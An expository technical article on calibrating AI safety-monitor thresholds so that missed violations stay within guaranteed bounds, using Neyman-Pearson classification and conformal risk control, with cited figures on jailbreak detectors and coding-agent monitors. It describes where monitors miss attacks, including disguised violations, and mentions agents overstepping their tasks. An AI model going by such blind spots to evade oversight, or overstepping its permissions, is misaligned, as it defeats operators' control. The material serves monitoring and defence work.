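# Setting AI monitor thresholds with guaranteed bounds on missed violations

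## What a monitor threshold decides

An AI monitor scores the behaviour of an AI model or its users for signs of a violation, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or a coding agent's attempt to delete a database that nobody asked it to touch. A higher score means the behaviour is more suspicious. The operator chooses a threshold, and the monitor flags every case that scores at or above it and clears the rest. Cleared cases go through. The operator may block a flagged case, send it to a human reviewer or pass it to a slower and better model.

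A lower threshold catches more violations but also interrupts more harmless work. Some operators want more than good test results. They want proof, from a limited number of labelled examples, that the share of violations the monitor misses will stay below a chosen limit. Most of the mathematics comes from general statistics, specifically conformal risk control, Neyman-Pearson classification (which sets the threshold from the ordered scores of known violations) and selective prediction (in which a system decides only the cases it can decide reliably). These methods have only recently been applied to language models. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) calibrated monitors this way in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, and knew of no earlier tool for monitoring language models that guaranteed anything about missed detections.

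### From a score to a flag

Probes are the monitors that need the least compute, because they are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, the numbers it already computes to produce its next word. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. If a probe's score exceeds the threshold, the system can run a safeguard instead of continuing its reply. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors on validation data, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks and 2 on false alarms for harmless security questions that look like attacks. These weights set how much each kind of error counts, but they don't limit the rate of any of them. The probe they selected missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks (prompts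 built to get round a model's refusals) and 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

Other monitors read text, such as the language model that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to recognise exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reads the user's prompt and checks the response in batches while the guarded model is still writing. The researchers set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and their final system, which adds probes, flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Nearly all such traffic is harmless, so setting the threshold this way fixes the rate of false alarms but puts no limit on misses. To find out what the final system missed, they had people attack it for more than 1,700 hours.

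A monitor can also read an agent's log. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that checks a coding agent's riskier actions before they run. The model gives a one-word verdict based on the user's messages and the agent's commands. If the verdict is to block, it checks the action again and reasons at length. Its strictness depends on the wording of its instructions rather than a numerical threshold, and the first check is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". There is still a trade-off between blocking harmless actions and missing dangerous ones. The first check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones, while the two checks together blocked 0.4% and missed 17%.

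Setting a threshold with a guarantee requires a numerical score, which a language model can provide. For its score, *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) used the probability that the model gives to the word "Unsafe" when it is about to state its verdict.

### Miss rate and false alarm rate

Write $S$ for the score and $t$ for the threshold. The two error rates are

$$\text{miss rate}(t) = P(S < t \mid \text{violation}), \qquad \text{false alarm rate}(t) = P(S \ge t \mid \text{harmless}).$$

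The miss rate is the share of violations that the monitor fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Engineers often call these the false negative rate and the false positive rate, and call one minus the miss rate "recall". Raising the threshold $t$ can only increase the miss rate and reduce the false alarm rate.

A miss rate therefore depends on both the monitor and the population of violations it is tested on. The 17% above comes from 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the monitor blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a controlled study, a miss rate of 11%. Human testers in that study approved 86% of the commands. On synthetic attacks from an outside red team, the miss rate was 7%, and Anthropic warns against reading that as the rate on real traffic.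 The monitor changed between the first measurement and the later ones, so the differences may partly reflect that change, but none of these figures alone is the product's miss rate.

### Why AUROC does not settle the matter

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of violations caught against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, AUROC, is the most common one-number summary of a monitor. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

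That definition doesn't include a threshold, and monitors with equal AUROC can perform very differently at a particular one. Suppose monitor A scores 10% of harmless cases above every violation and the other 90% below every violation. Monitor B scores 10% of violations below every harmless case and the other 90% above every harmless case. Both have an AUROC of 0.9. If the operator can tolerate 5% false alarms, A catches nothing and B catches 90% of violations. If the operator can miss at most 5% of violations, A can meet that limit with 10% false alarms, while B can meet it only by flagging every harmless case. Which monitor is better therefore depends on whether the operator most needs to limit false alarms or missed violations, and AUROC doesn't take that into account.

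Real monitors come close to monitor A. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested several jailbreak detectors on twelve families of attack. With Llama-2 as the guarded model, one detector had an AUROC of 0.942 on a family that appends an adversarial suffix to the request. A threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate gave 5.4%, and the detector caught 11.4% of those attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 7.6%, it caught all of them. Most of the attacks evidently scored in a narrow band just below the highest-scoring 5.4% of harmless prompts.

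Moving the threshold can greatly change how many violations a monitor catches, even when its scores stay the same. Chegini and colleagues trained a safety classifier to reason before giving its verdict. At its default threshold, it caught 76.9% of unsafe texts and flagged 15.3% of safe ones. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of safe texts, it caught 13.8% of unsafe ones. Without the reasoning, it caught 40.0% at the same false alarm rate, even though reasoning tended to improve overall accuracy.

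*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a starker case. A probe on a tool-using agent had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of 38 cases containing an unsafe attempt. Part of that gap arises because the AUROC counts single attempts, while the alarm figures count cases of up to ten attempts each. A second result, from a different probe, avoids this mismatch. Retraining that probe to do well at low false alarm rates lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised the share of targets it caught from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. The experiment was exploratory, and a version aimed at a stricter false alarm limit did worse, so it doesn't establish a reliable training method, but it does show that AUROC can fall while detection improves.

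AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare violations are. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes for faulty tool calls, reasonably counts this as an advantage when comparing models that err at different rates. But when violations are rare, most of an operator's workload can be false alerts, which AUROC doesn't show. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks.

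### A running example

A hypothetical coding agent performs 1,000,000 actions a month, of which 1,000 are violations. The unit counted is one action. Scores for harmless actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and scores for violations follow N(3.7,1). The operator will accept a miss rate of at most α = 5%.

In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so the threshold that misses exactly 5% of violations is 3.7 − 1.645 = 2.055. About 2% of harmless scores lie above that threshold. Each month the monitor flags about 20,930 actions, of which 950 are violations and about 19,980 are harmless. It clears the other 979,070, including 50 violations. The monitor raises about 21 false alarms for every violation it catches, even though its AUROC is 0.996, higher than that of any detector mentioned so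 far.

People describe what gets through such a monitor in three ways that are easy to confuse: the share of violations the monitor misses, the share of cleared cases that are violations, and the number of violations missed. In the running example, these are 5%, about 0.005% and 50 a month. The table shows how the same change can affect the three measures differently.

| Situation | Miss rate | Share of cleared actions that are violations | Violations missed per month |
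|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 5% | 0.005% | 50 |
| Ten times the traffic, same mix | 5% | 0.005% | 500 |
| Same traffic, ten times as many violations | 5% | 0.05% | 500 |
| Monitor switched off | 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The last row matters most for judging claims about monitors. When violations are rare, the share of cleared cases that are violations (the "selective risk" of selective prediction) is tiny even if the monitor catches none of them. A vendor whose product flags nothing could therefore truthfully advertise that 99.9% of the actions it lets through are harmless.

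A limit on the miss rate doesn't have this weakness, but it doesn't by itself limit the number of missed violations, because nobody knows how many violations there were. Reviewing every flagged action makes it possible to calculate that limit. If reviewers confirm 950 violations and the miss rate is at most 5%, then there were at most about 950 / 0.95 = 1,000 violations in all, and the monitor missed at most about 50.

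### What a guarantee promises

The threshold of 2.055 came from knowing both bell curves. A real operator instead chooses the threshold using a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases not used to train the monitor. In the running example, this set contains n = 100 violations. The true miss rate will often exceed 5% if the operator takes the obvious approach of setting the threshold at the sixth-lowest of their scores, so that exactly five of the 100 fall below it. This happens for about six calibration sets in ten, because the 100 violations are only a sample.

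Two standard kinds of guarantee improve on this. An average guarantee limits the miss rate to α on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. Suppose α is 5%, and half of those sets lead to a threshold that misses 2% of violations while the other half lead to one that misses 8%. The average is 5%, so the guarantee holds, but an operator with one of the worse sets would keep missing 8%.

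A high-confidence guarantee rules that situation out by requiring that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the resulting threshold has a miss rate of at most α. With δ = 5%, as in the running example, at least 95 of every 100 calibration sets must lead to a miss rate of 5% or less. The guarantee does not limit the miss rate for the other five. Schirmer and colleagues note that it requires a more cautious threshold and usually a larger calibration set, and they suggest using it where a single violation would do serious harm.

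Both promises rest on an assumption about how the calibration cases relate to future ones. The stronger assumption is that all the cases are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each comes from the same distribution and none affects another. Violations picked at random from the long record of an agent whose behaviour doesn't change nearly meet this assumption. The weaker assumption, exchangeability, requires only that shuffling calibration and future cases together would leave their joint distribution unchanged. If you shuffle a finished log of 1,000 violations and draw 100 for calibration, those 100 are exchangeable with the remaining 900, but the cases aren't independent, because each draw changes which ones remain.

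Exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee, but Gao points out that a high-confidence limit on the error rate in future cases also requires independence. If an operator's 100 violations come from ten sessions, and in each session one bad decision by the agent led to the next, the operator has fewer than 100 independent violations.

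## Guaranteeing the miss rate with high confidence: Neyman-Pearson classification

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved an idealised version of the operator's problem. A statistical test can make two kinds of error, and they worked out which test makes one kind least often among all tests that keep the other below a fixed limit. Neyman-Pearson classification applies this idea to classifiers trained on data. For a monitor, this means minimising false alarms while keeping the rate of missed violations below the limit.

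### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

Let $f_V(x)$ be the probability density of a case $x$ among violations and $f_H(x)$ its density among harmless cases. The lemma states that the best monitor flags $x$ whenever

$$\frac{f_V(x)}{f_H(x)} \ge c,$$

with the constant $c$ chosen so that the miss rate is exactly α. No other monitor with a miss rate of at most α has a lower false alarm rate.

The proof is short. Write $\phi^*(x)=1$ if this monitor flags $x$ and 0 if it doesn't, and write $\phi(x)$ for the decision of any rival that also misses at most α. Where $f_V - c f_H$ is zero or positive, $\phi^*$ is 1, so $\phi^*-\phi$ can't be negative. Where $f_V - c f_H$ is negative, $\phi^*$ is 0, so $\phi^*-\phi$ can't be positive. The product of the two is therefore never negative, and adding it up over all cases gives

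$$(\text{share of violations caught by } \phi^*) - (\text{share caught by } \phi) \;\ge\; c\,\big[\text{false alarm rate}(\phi^*) - \text{false alarm rate}(\phi)\big].$$

The rival catches at least as many violations as $\phi^*$, so the left side is zero or less. The false alarm rate of $\phi^*$ therefore can't be higher than the rival's.

In the running example, the ratio is $e^{3.7s-6.845}$ for an action with score $s$. It rises with the score, so no rule based on the score can do better than a threshold. The threshold of 2.055 flags actions whose scores are at least 2.1 times as likely among violations as among harmless actions.

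A monitor built to make as few total errors as possible would flag an action only if the ratio exceeded 999, which means a score above 3.72, because harmless actions outnumber violations 999 to 1. It would raise about 100 false alarms a month and miss 507 of the 1,000 violations. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives a milder example. When the other class is twice as common as the protected class, the classifier with the fewest total errors gets 25.7% of the protected class wrong. The Neyman-Pearson rule keeps the protected class's error rate at 5% whatever the proportions, because it measures each error rate within a single class.

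An operator could also assign a weight to each kind of error, as Google's researchers did with false alarms and missed attacks for their Gemini probes. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, point out that this is equivalent to limiting the miss rate when the distributions are fully known, since every limit corresponds to some set of weights. They prefer setting a limit because a particular weight is hard to justify, whereas policy can often guide the choice of a limit.

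Papers on Neyman-Pearson classification call the error they limit the "type I error", and Fan and colleagues warn that its practical meaning depends on which class is numbered 0. In most of the work below, class 0 is the dangerous one, such as patients with cancer, so the type I error rate is the miss rate. Schirmer and colleagues, writing about language models, use "type I" for false alarms.

### The umbrella algorithm

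The lemma takes both densities as known, and a real operator knows neither. Earlier attempts to learn such a rule from data needed very large samples or strong assumptions about the features. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, proposed a method that works with any classifier that gives a score, and for that reason called it an umbrella algorithm. Their scores run the other way, with high values meaning harmless. Translated, the steps are:

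1. Split the labelled violations at random into two halves.
2. Train the scoring model on the first half together with all the labelled harmless cases.
3. Score the second half, which contains n violations, and sort the scores from lowest to highest: $S_{(1)} \le S_{(2)} \le \dots \le S_{(n)}$.
4. Calculate a rank k from n, α and δ.
5. Use $S_{(k)}$ as the threshold, and flag every case that scores at or above it.

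An operator who already has a monitor can start at step 3, using violations that weren't used to train it. The rank in step 4 doesn't depend on the scores, so the guarantee holds however good the monitor is, though a worse monitor raises more false alarms. Harmless cases aren't needed after step 2. Tong, Feng and Li also repeated the random split several times and combined the resulting classifiers by voting. In their simulations this kept the miss rate under control and reduced false alarms, but their theorem covers only a single split.

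The held-out half is necessary because a model looks better on the data it was fitted to than on new data. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Huang, 2026) simulated disease tests that combined three or six biomarkers, using the same patients to set both the weights and the threshold. The tests were meant to detect 95% of cases, but on new patients they detected fewer than that on average, and an unlucky sample could lower the rate further. The paper proposes a correction that estimates the shortfall by repeatedly halving the data. With this correction, the operator doesn't need to hold out any violations, but the supporting theory holds only for large samples.

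Neural networks can miss the target by much more. In *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified molecules as toxic or safe. Networks without calibration exceeded the intended error rate in 70–90% of repeated experiments, even when their overall accuracy was high. When the umbrella algorithm set the threshold, the error stayed at the chosen level on all four datasets.

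### Choosing the rank

Let $q$ be the score that a share α of all violations fall below. The threshold $S_{(k)}$ has too high a miss rate when it lies above $q$, and this happens when fewer than k of the calibration violations score below $q$. Each of the n violations independently has probability α of doing so, which makes their number a binomial random variable. The probability of failure is therefore

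$$P\big(\text{miss rate} > \alpha\big) = P\big(\text{Binomial}(n,\alpha) \le k-1\big) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j}.$$

The operator chooses the largest k for which this is at most δ, since a higher threshold means fewer false alarms.

The same result follows from the distribution of the miss rate. If scores are continuous, the share of violations scoring below a randomly drawn violation is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The miss rate at $S_{(k)}$ is therefore distributed like the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, which is Beta(k, n−k+1) with mean k/(n+1). An average guarantee requires only that this mean be at most α.

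For n = 100 and α = 5%, the probability of failure is 0.6% at k = 1, 3.7% at k = 2 and 11.8% at k = 3. With δ = 5%, the operator must choose k = 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest violation score and only one calibration violation falls below it. The naive rule of accepting five misses corresponds to k = 6 and fails 61.6% of the time.

How much the operator gives up for this caution depends on how many violations they have. The table applies the rule to the running example with α = δ = 5% and gives medians over the calibration sets the operator might draw.

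| Violations in the calibration set | Calibration misses allowed | Median true miss rate | False alarms a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 1.2% | 76,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.7% | 58,000 |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.9% | 27,000 |
| Distribution known exactly | – | 5% | 20,000 |

With 100 labelled violations, the operator gets nearly three times as many false alarms as someone who knew the distribution. Most of the extra alarms come from uncertainty about where the lowest 5% of violations lie, and more labelled violations would remove those alarms without changing the monitor.

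### The exact bound and looser ones

The rule is equivalent to a confidence bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Suppose a fixed threshold misses m of n violations. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the miss rate at which the chance of seeing m or fewer misses would be just δ:

$$U(m) = \text{Beta}^{-1}(1-\delta;\; m+1,\; n-m),$$

where $\text{Beta}^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the Beta distribution. At δ = 5%, one miss in 100 gives an upper bound of 4.7%, and two misses give 6.2%. Raising the threshold for as long as the bound stays at or below 5% leads to the same k = 2.

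The procedure needs no correction for trying many thresholds on the same violations. Such a correction is normally required because each attempt is another chance for a bad threshold to look acceptable by luck. Here, the miss rate can only rise with the threshold, so the procedure fails only if the threshold it chooses exceeds $q$, and the binomial formula already gives the probability of that.

The bound also works for monitors that have no score. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, apply it to language models that answer only "block" or "allow". They vary the model's prompt instead of a threshold, count the missed attacks on held-out examples, and accept a prompt only if the upper bound on the miss rate is at most α. Unlike thresholds, prompts have no natural order, so testing several requires a correction.

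Looser bounds can be expensive. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool in machine learning theory, gives the upper bound

$$\frac{m}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For n = 100 and δ = 5%, the second term is already 12.2%, so this bound cannot certify a 5% miss rate even if the monitor caught all 100 violations. Certifying 5% would take 600 violations without a miss, compared with 59 for the exact bound. The inequality is loose because it allows for as much random variation as a 50% miss rate would produce, and the number of misses varies much less when misses are rare.

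Schirmer and colleagues use a tighter alternative, the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound, which applies to any loss between 0 and 1. With no misses it agrees with the exact bound, but with one miss in 100 it bounds the probability of failure at 8.4%, where the exact figure is 3.7%. An operator using it in the running example would have to choose k = 1, and the median monitor would raise about 108,000 false alarms a month instead of 58,000. Because a missed violation is a yes-or-no event, there is no reason to use anything but the exact bound.

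### The minimum number of violations

The most cautious threshold the algorithm can choose is the lowest violation score, k = 1. It fails with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$, the chance that none of the n violations falls in the lowest α of the distribution. A guarantee therefore requires

$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

At δ = 5% this means 59 violations for a miss rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, or roughly 3/α. Greater confidence is cheap by comparison. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.5% raises the minimum for a 5% miss rate from 59 to 104, while cutting α by the same factor multiplies it by ten. (Tong, Feng and Li also give 45 violations for α = 10%, δ = 5% and 29 for α = 5%, δ = 10%, but the formula shows that they have these two figures the wrong way round.)

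These minimums rule out some guarantees an operator might want. Anthropic tested an early version of its coding monitor on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. Even if the monitor had caught all 52, the sample would have been too small to certify a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence.

Pooling different kinds of violation makes it easier to reach the minimum number of examples, but the guarantee then covers only the mixture. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) set thresholds to miss 5% of images showing fire or smoke. The detectors met that target overall, but only because they missed fewer of the easier images; they missed 8–9% of images with smoke alone. That experiment used an average guarantee, but a high-confidence guarantee over a mixture has the same weakness. An operator would need at least 59 examples of each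 kind of violation to guarantee a 5% miss rate for each separately.

With fewer violations than the minimum, only a threshold that flags everything is certain to respect the limit. The operator can instead accept a higher α or δ, or make assumptions about the shape of the score distribution. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, made such assumptions for medical data such as a lung cancer dataset with only 31 cases of the rarer disease. They assumed that the features in each class follow a normal distribution and calculated the threshold from the estimated means and covariances, so their method has no minimum number of violations.

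Such an assumption, when true, reduces the number of violations needed to set the threshold. In the running example the scores are normally distributed, and a textbook tolerance limit based on 31 violations would put the threshold near 1.5, about where the umbrella algorithm puts it with 100. But the calculation uses the bulk of the violations to infer where the lowest 5% lie. If a few violations come from an unfamiliar kind of attack that the monitor gives very low scores, those scores can't be inferred from the rest.

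*Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026) considers targets below 1/n, such as a 0.1% miss rate with n = 100 violations. In that example, setting the threshold at the lowest violation score would meet the target with a probability of only 9.5%. The paper uses extreme value theory, which describes the largest or smallest values in a sample, to estimate how far below that score the threshold should be. The estimate uses roughly the √n lowest scores, so ten when n = 100. It assumes a light tail that quickly approaches a standard form, and some common distributions, including the log-normal, don't satisfy this. Gruffaz et al. say that the assumptions are hard and sometimes impossible to check, and they treat the theory mainly as motivation for the method. The method did well against standard methods on data about credit card fraud, corruption and cancer screening,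 but these results don't guarantee the miss rate of a new monitor.

### Testing the algorithm, and NP-ROC bands

Tong, Feng and Li tested the umbrella algorithm on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 cases each, about half from each class. They drew the scores from two normal distributions two standard deviations apart, so there was no model to train and any failure could only come from the choice of threshold. When they set the threshold so that the measured error was at most 5%, the true error exceeded 5% in about half of the datasets. Five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five equal parts and averages the error over them, also failed about half the time, because with a fixed score that average is the same as the error on the whole sample. The umbrella algorithm kept the true error below 5% in at least 95% of the datasets, as intended.

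In another test, about 30% of thresholds chosen from an ordinary ROC curve drawn on separate test data had error rates above the limit. An ROC curve shows the error rates measured in one sample, but not how far the true rates might be from them.

An NP-ROC band is a graph for comparing candidate thresholds. For each threshold, the horizontal axis shows the lowest miss rate the operator can guarantee with confidence 1 − δ. The vertical axis shows the share of harmless cases the monitor would clear, as a range between a lower and an upper confidence bound. To calculate this range, the operator must also set aside some harmless cases. For any given threshold, the limit on the miss rate holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and the range holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

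The band helps operators who have no particular α in mind. Tong, Feng and Li applied it to a dataset for predicting state-led mass killings, in which only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded a killing. For a random forest, the band suggested that forecasters who can accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases could limit the miss rate to about 20% with 90% confidence. The band can also show that one classifier is better than another at low miss rates, even if it is worse at higher ones. Its confidence level applies to each point separately, though, so an operator who picks the most attractive point after seeing the whole band has somewhat less than the stated confidence in it. Certifying the chosen α on fresh violations would restore the full level.

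### Tied scores

The binomial formula gives the exact probability of failure when scores are continuous. Many monitors give coarse scores, such as a severity from 1 to 5, so several violations share the same value. Tong, Feng and Li's proof covers these ties, and the probability of failure is at most the binomial figure, provided that the monitor flags cases that score exactly at the threshold. If it cleared them, it would also clear every violation tied at that value, and the guarantee could fail.

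Ties can make the guarantee useless in practice. If the second-lowest severity among 100 violations is 2, and half of all harmless traffic also has a severity of 2, the operator has to flag that entire half. Breaking ties at random would restore the exact probability and clear some of these cases, but whether the monitor flags a case would then depend partly on chance.

Tied scores cause the most trouble at the bottom of the scale. All the missed images that Sandireddy examined had a score of 0.00, because the detector had found nothing in them. No threshold above zero can catch such images, and a threshold of zero flags everything. Tightening the target miss rate from 5% to 1% raised false alarms from 1–3% to 7–22%. A language model would cause the same problem if it gave the lowest possible score to violations it didn't understand.

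### Mislabelled calibration cases

The derivation assumes that every case in the calibration set is a violation. Harmless cases mislabeled as violations usually have low scores, so they pull the threshold down. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, found that the umbrella algorithm keeps its guarantee despite such errors but becomes far too cautious. In the running example, if five of the 100 supposed violations are harmless actions, the second-lowest score will typically be around −0.5, and the monitor will flag more than two thirds of all harmless actions.

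Their correction estimates how much the errors inflate the apparent miss rate. Let $v$ be the share of cases labelled as violations that really are violations, and $h$ the share of cases labelled harmless that are in fact violations. Let $\tilde M(t)$ and $\tilde C(t)$ be the shares of the two labelled groups that score below $t$. If the errors don't depend on what a case looks like, then

$$\text{true miss rate}(t) = \tilde M(t) - \frac{1-v}{v-h}\,\big[\tilde C(t) - \tilde M(t)\big].$$

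In the running example with $v$ = 95% and $h$ close to zero, the threshold of 2.055 appears to miss 9.7% of violations. Subtracting the second term, 4.7%, gives the true miss rate of 5%. The adjusted algorithm calculates the exact binomial bound on the apparent miss rate at each candidate threshold, subtracts an estimate of the second term from separate data, and chooses the highest threshold at which the result is at most α. The probability of failure is then δ plus terms that shrink as the samples grow.

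The operator has to supply $v$ and $h$, and it matters a great deal whether an incorrect value is too high or too low. Yao and colleagues simulated labels with 5% errors in each group, using 2,000 cases per group and setting both α and δ to 10%.

| Error rate given to the algorithm | Share of runs with too high a miss rate | Average false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (too high) | 46.2% | 17.4% |
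| 5% (correct) | 8.7% | 20.1% |
| 3% (too low) | 0.5% | 23.0% |
| No correction | 0% | 26.8% |

Overestimating the noise broke the guarantee. The failure rate was only 13.6% with 200 cases per group but rose with more data, because a larger sample shrinks the safety margin for random error but not the mistake in the correction. Even estimates that are right on average aren't good enough, because they are too high about half the time. Yao and colleagues therefore ask experts for a noise level that is sure to be below the true one. A newer method, in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026), estimates the noise from the data, but controls the error only in the limit of large samples.

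The correction helped moderately on real data. Yao and colleagues flipped some labels in a collection of 4,601 emails and aimed to limit how often legitimate email was classified as spam. With a random forest, the correction reduced the share of spam that got through from 15.2% to 12.0%, and the error rate on legitimate email exceeded its limit in 8% of runs, within the 10% allowed.

For a small calibration set, it may be simpler to recheck the labels. With 100 violations, the threshold depends on the two lowest scores, so experts can focus on the lowest-scoring examples. But they may also mistake a subtle violation for harmless behavior, and removing it raises the threshold.

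Labelling errors are more dangerous when the people or models that label the data miss the same well-disguised violations that the monitor scores low. Those cases never enter the calibration set, so the violations in it are easier to detect than violations in general, and the true miss rate can be far above α. The correction doesn't help, because it assumes that errors are unrelated to what a case looks like. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which studies language models as imperfect judges, estimates the judge's error rates on a smaller set of cases with ground-truth labels. For a monitor, that set would have to include cases that both the judge and the monitor rate as harmless, or it would miss the disguised violations too.

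## Guaranteeing the miss rate on average: conformal risk control

With 100 labelled violations, the umbrella algorithm lets only one fall below the threshold, because its bound on the miss rate must hold for nearly every calibration set the operator might draw. An operator who only needs the miss rate to be at most 5% on average can let four fall below the threshold, and needs at least 19 labelled violations instead of 59. The method behind this average guarantee comes from conformal prediction, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s.

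### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to the output of any trained model. A photo classifier, for example, returns a set of labels that contains the right one with probability at least 1 − α. The split version, which dates from 2002, measures how badly the right label fits each of n held-out examples and finds the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest of these values. For a new example, it then returns every label that fits at least that well. The guarantee holds if the new example is exchangeable with the held-out ones, because it is then equally likely to take any of the n+1 places in their joint ranking.

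The same ranking argument applies to a monitor's threshold. Without ties, a new violation scores below the k-th lowest of n calibration violations with probability k/(n+1). The operator therefore sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, using the largest k that keeps this probability at or below α, which is k = ⌊α(n+1)⌋.

Sandireddy used this rule for the fire and smoke detectors. To test it, he split the images into random halves 200 times, set the threshold on one half and counted misses on the other. The average miss rate was at or just below the target in all 18 combinations of detector, scoring rule and target, though the rate on single splits varied by about one percentage point. A conventional fixed threshold of 0.5 missed 17.3% of the fire and smoke images with one detector and 8.4% with the other.

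### The rule for missed violations

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from yes-or-no errors to any loss that has an upper limit and can only move one way as the threshold rises. Let $\hat M(t)$ be the share of calibration violations that score below $t$. For missed violations, the rule is to choose the highest $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat M(t) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

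If m of the n violations score below $t$, the left side equals (m+1)/(n+1), which is what the miss rate would be if the next violation were also missed.

In the running example, with n = 100 and α = 5%, m+1 can be at most 5.05. At most four calibration violations may therefore fall below the threshold, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest violation score. The expected miss rate is 5/101, or 4.95%. The naive rule uses the sixth-lowest score, which gives an expected miss rate of 5.9% and violates even the average guarantee.

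The calibration set must be large enough to permit m = 0, which requires 1/(n+1) ≤ α. That means at least 19 violations for a 5% miss rate, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%, about a third of what the high-confidence guarantee needs. With fewer, the rule flags everything. The 52 real cases of overstepping that Anthropic collected, too few for the high-confidence guarantee, would be enough for a 5% miss rate here. If the monitor gave numerical scores, the threshold would be the second-lowest of the 52 scores.

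### Why the rule works

Let $L_i(t)$ be 1 if the monitor misses violation $i$ at threshold $t$ and 0 if the monitor flags it. Violations $1$ to $n$ are the calibration set, and violation $n+1$ is the next one to occur.

Imagine an operator who already knows the next violation's score. This operator sets $t^*$ as the highest threshold that misses at most a share α of all n+1 violations. The value of $t^*$ depends on the n+1 scores but not on their order. Exchangeability makes each of them equally likely to have come last, so

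$$E\big[L_{n+1}(t^*)\big] = E\left[\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} L_i(t^*)\right] \le \alpha.$$

The real operator doesn't know $L_{n+1}$, but it can't be more than 1, and replacing it with 1 gives the rule above. This can only overstate the losses, so every threshold that passes the real rule also passes the imaginary operator's, and the real threshold $\hat t$ is no higher than $t^*$. This step works only if the loss has an upper limit. If the limit is B instead of 1, the correction becomes B/(n+1), and if there is no limit, no calibration set is large enough.

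The last step uses monotonicity. Lowering a threshold can't turn a flagged violation into a cleared one, so $L_{n+1}(\hat t) \le L_{n+1}(t^*)$, and the expected miss rate at $\hat t$ is also at most α. Some losses, such as a sum of misses and false alarms, aren't monotone. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the rule can fail almost completely for such losses. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) recover guarantees under extra stability conditions.

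### Why 44% of thresholds miss more than 5%

The expected miss rate of 4.95% is an average over calibration sets. The operator has only one. Its true miss rate exceeds 5% whenever four or fewer of 100 violations fall in the lowest-scoring 5% of the distribution, and

$$P\big(\text{Binomial}(100,\,0.05) \le 4\big) = 43.6\%.$$

This is consistent with the guarantee. Across calibration sets, the miss rate follows a Beta(5, 96) distribution, with a mean of 4.95% and a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. One calibration set in 20 gives a miss rate below 2.0%, and one in 20 gives a miss rate above 8.9%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the distribution's tail determines how often a calibration set gives a high miss rate.

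More calibration data makes overshoots smaller but not rarer. With 1,000 violations, the miss rate exceeds 5% for 48% of calibration sets, because its mean is very close to 5% and its distribution is nearly symmetric. But it exceeds 6.2% for only one set in 20. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, suggest about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes, but an operator may find it hard to collect that many real violations.

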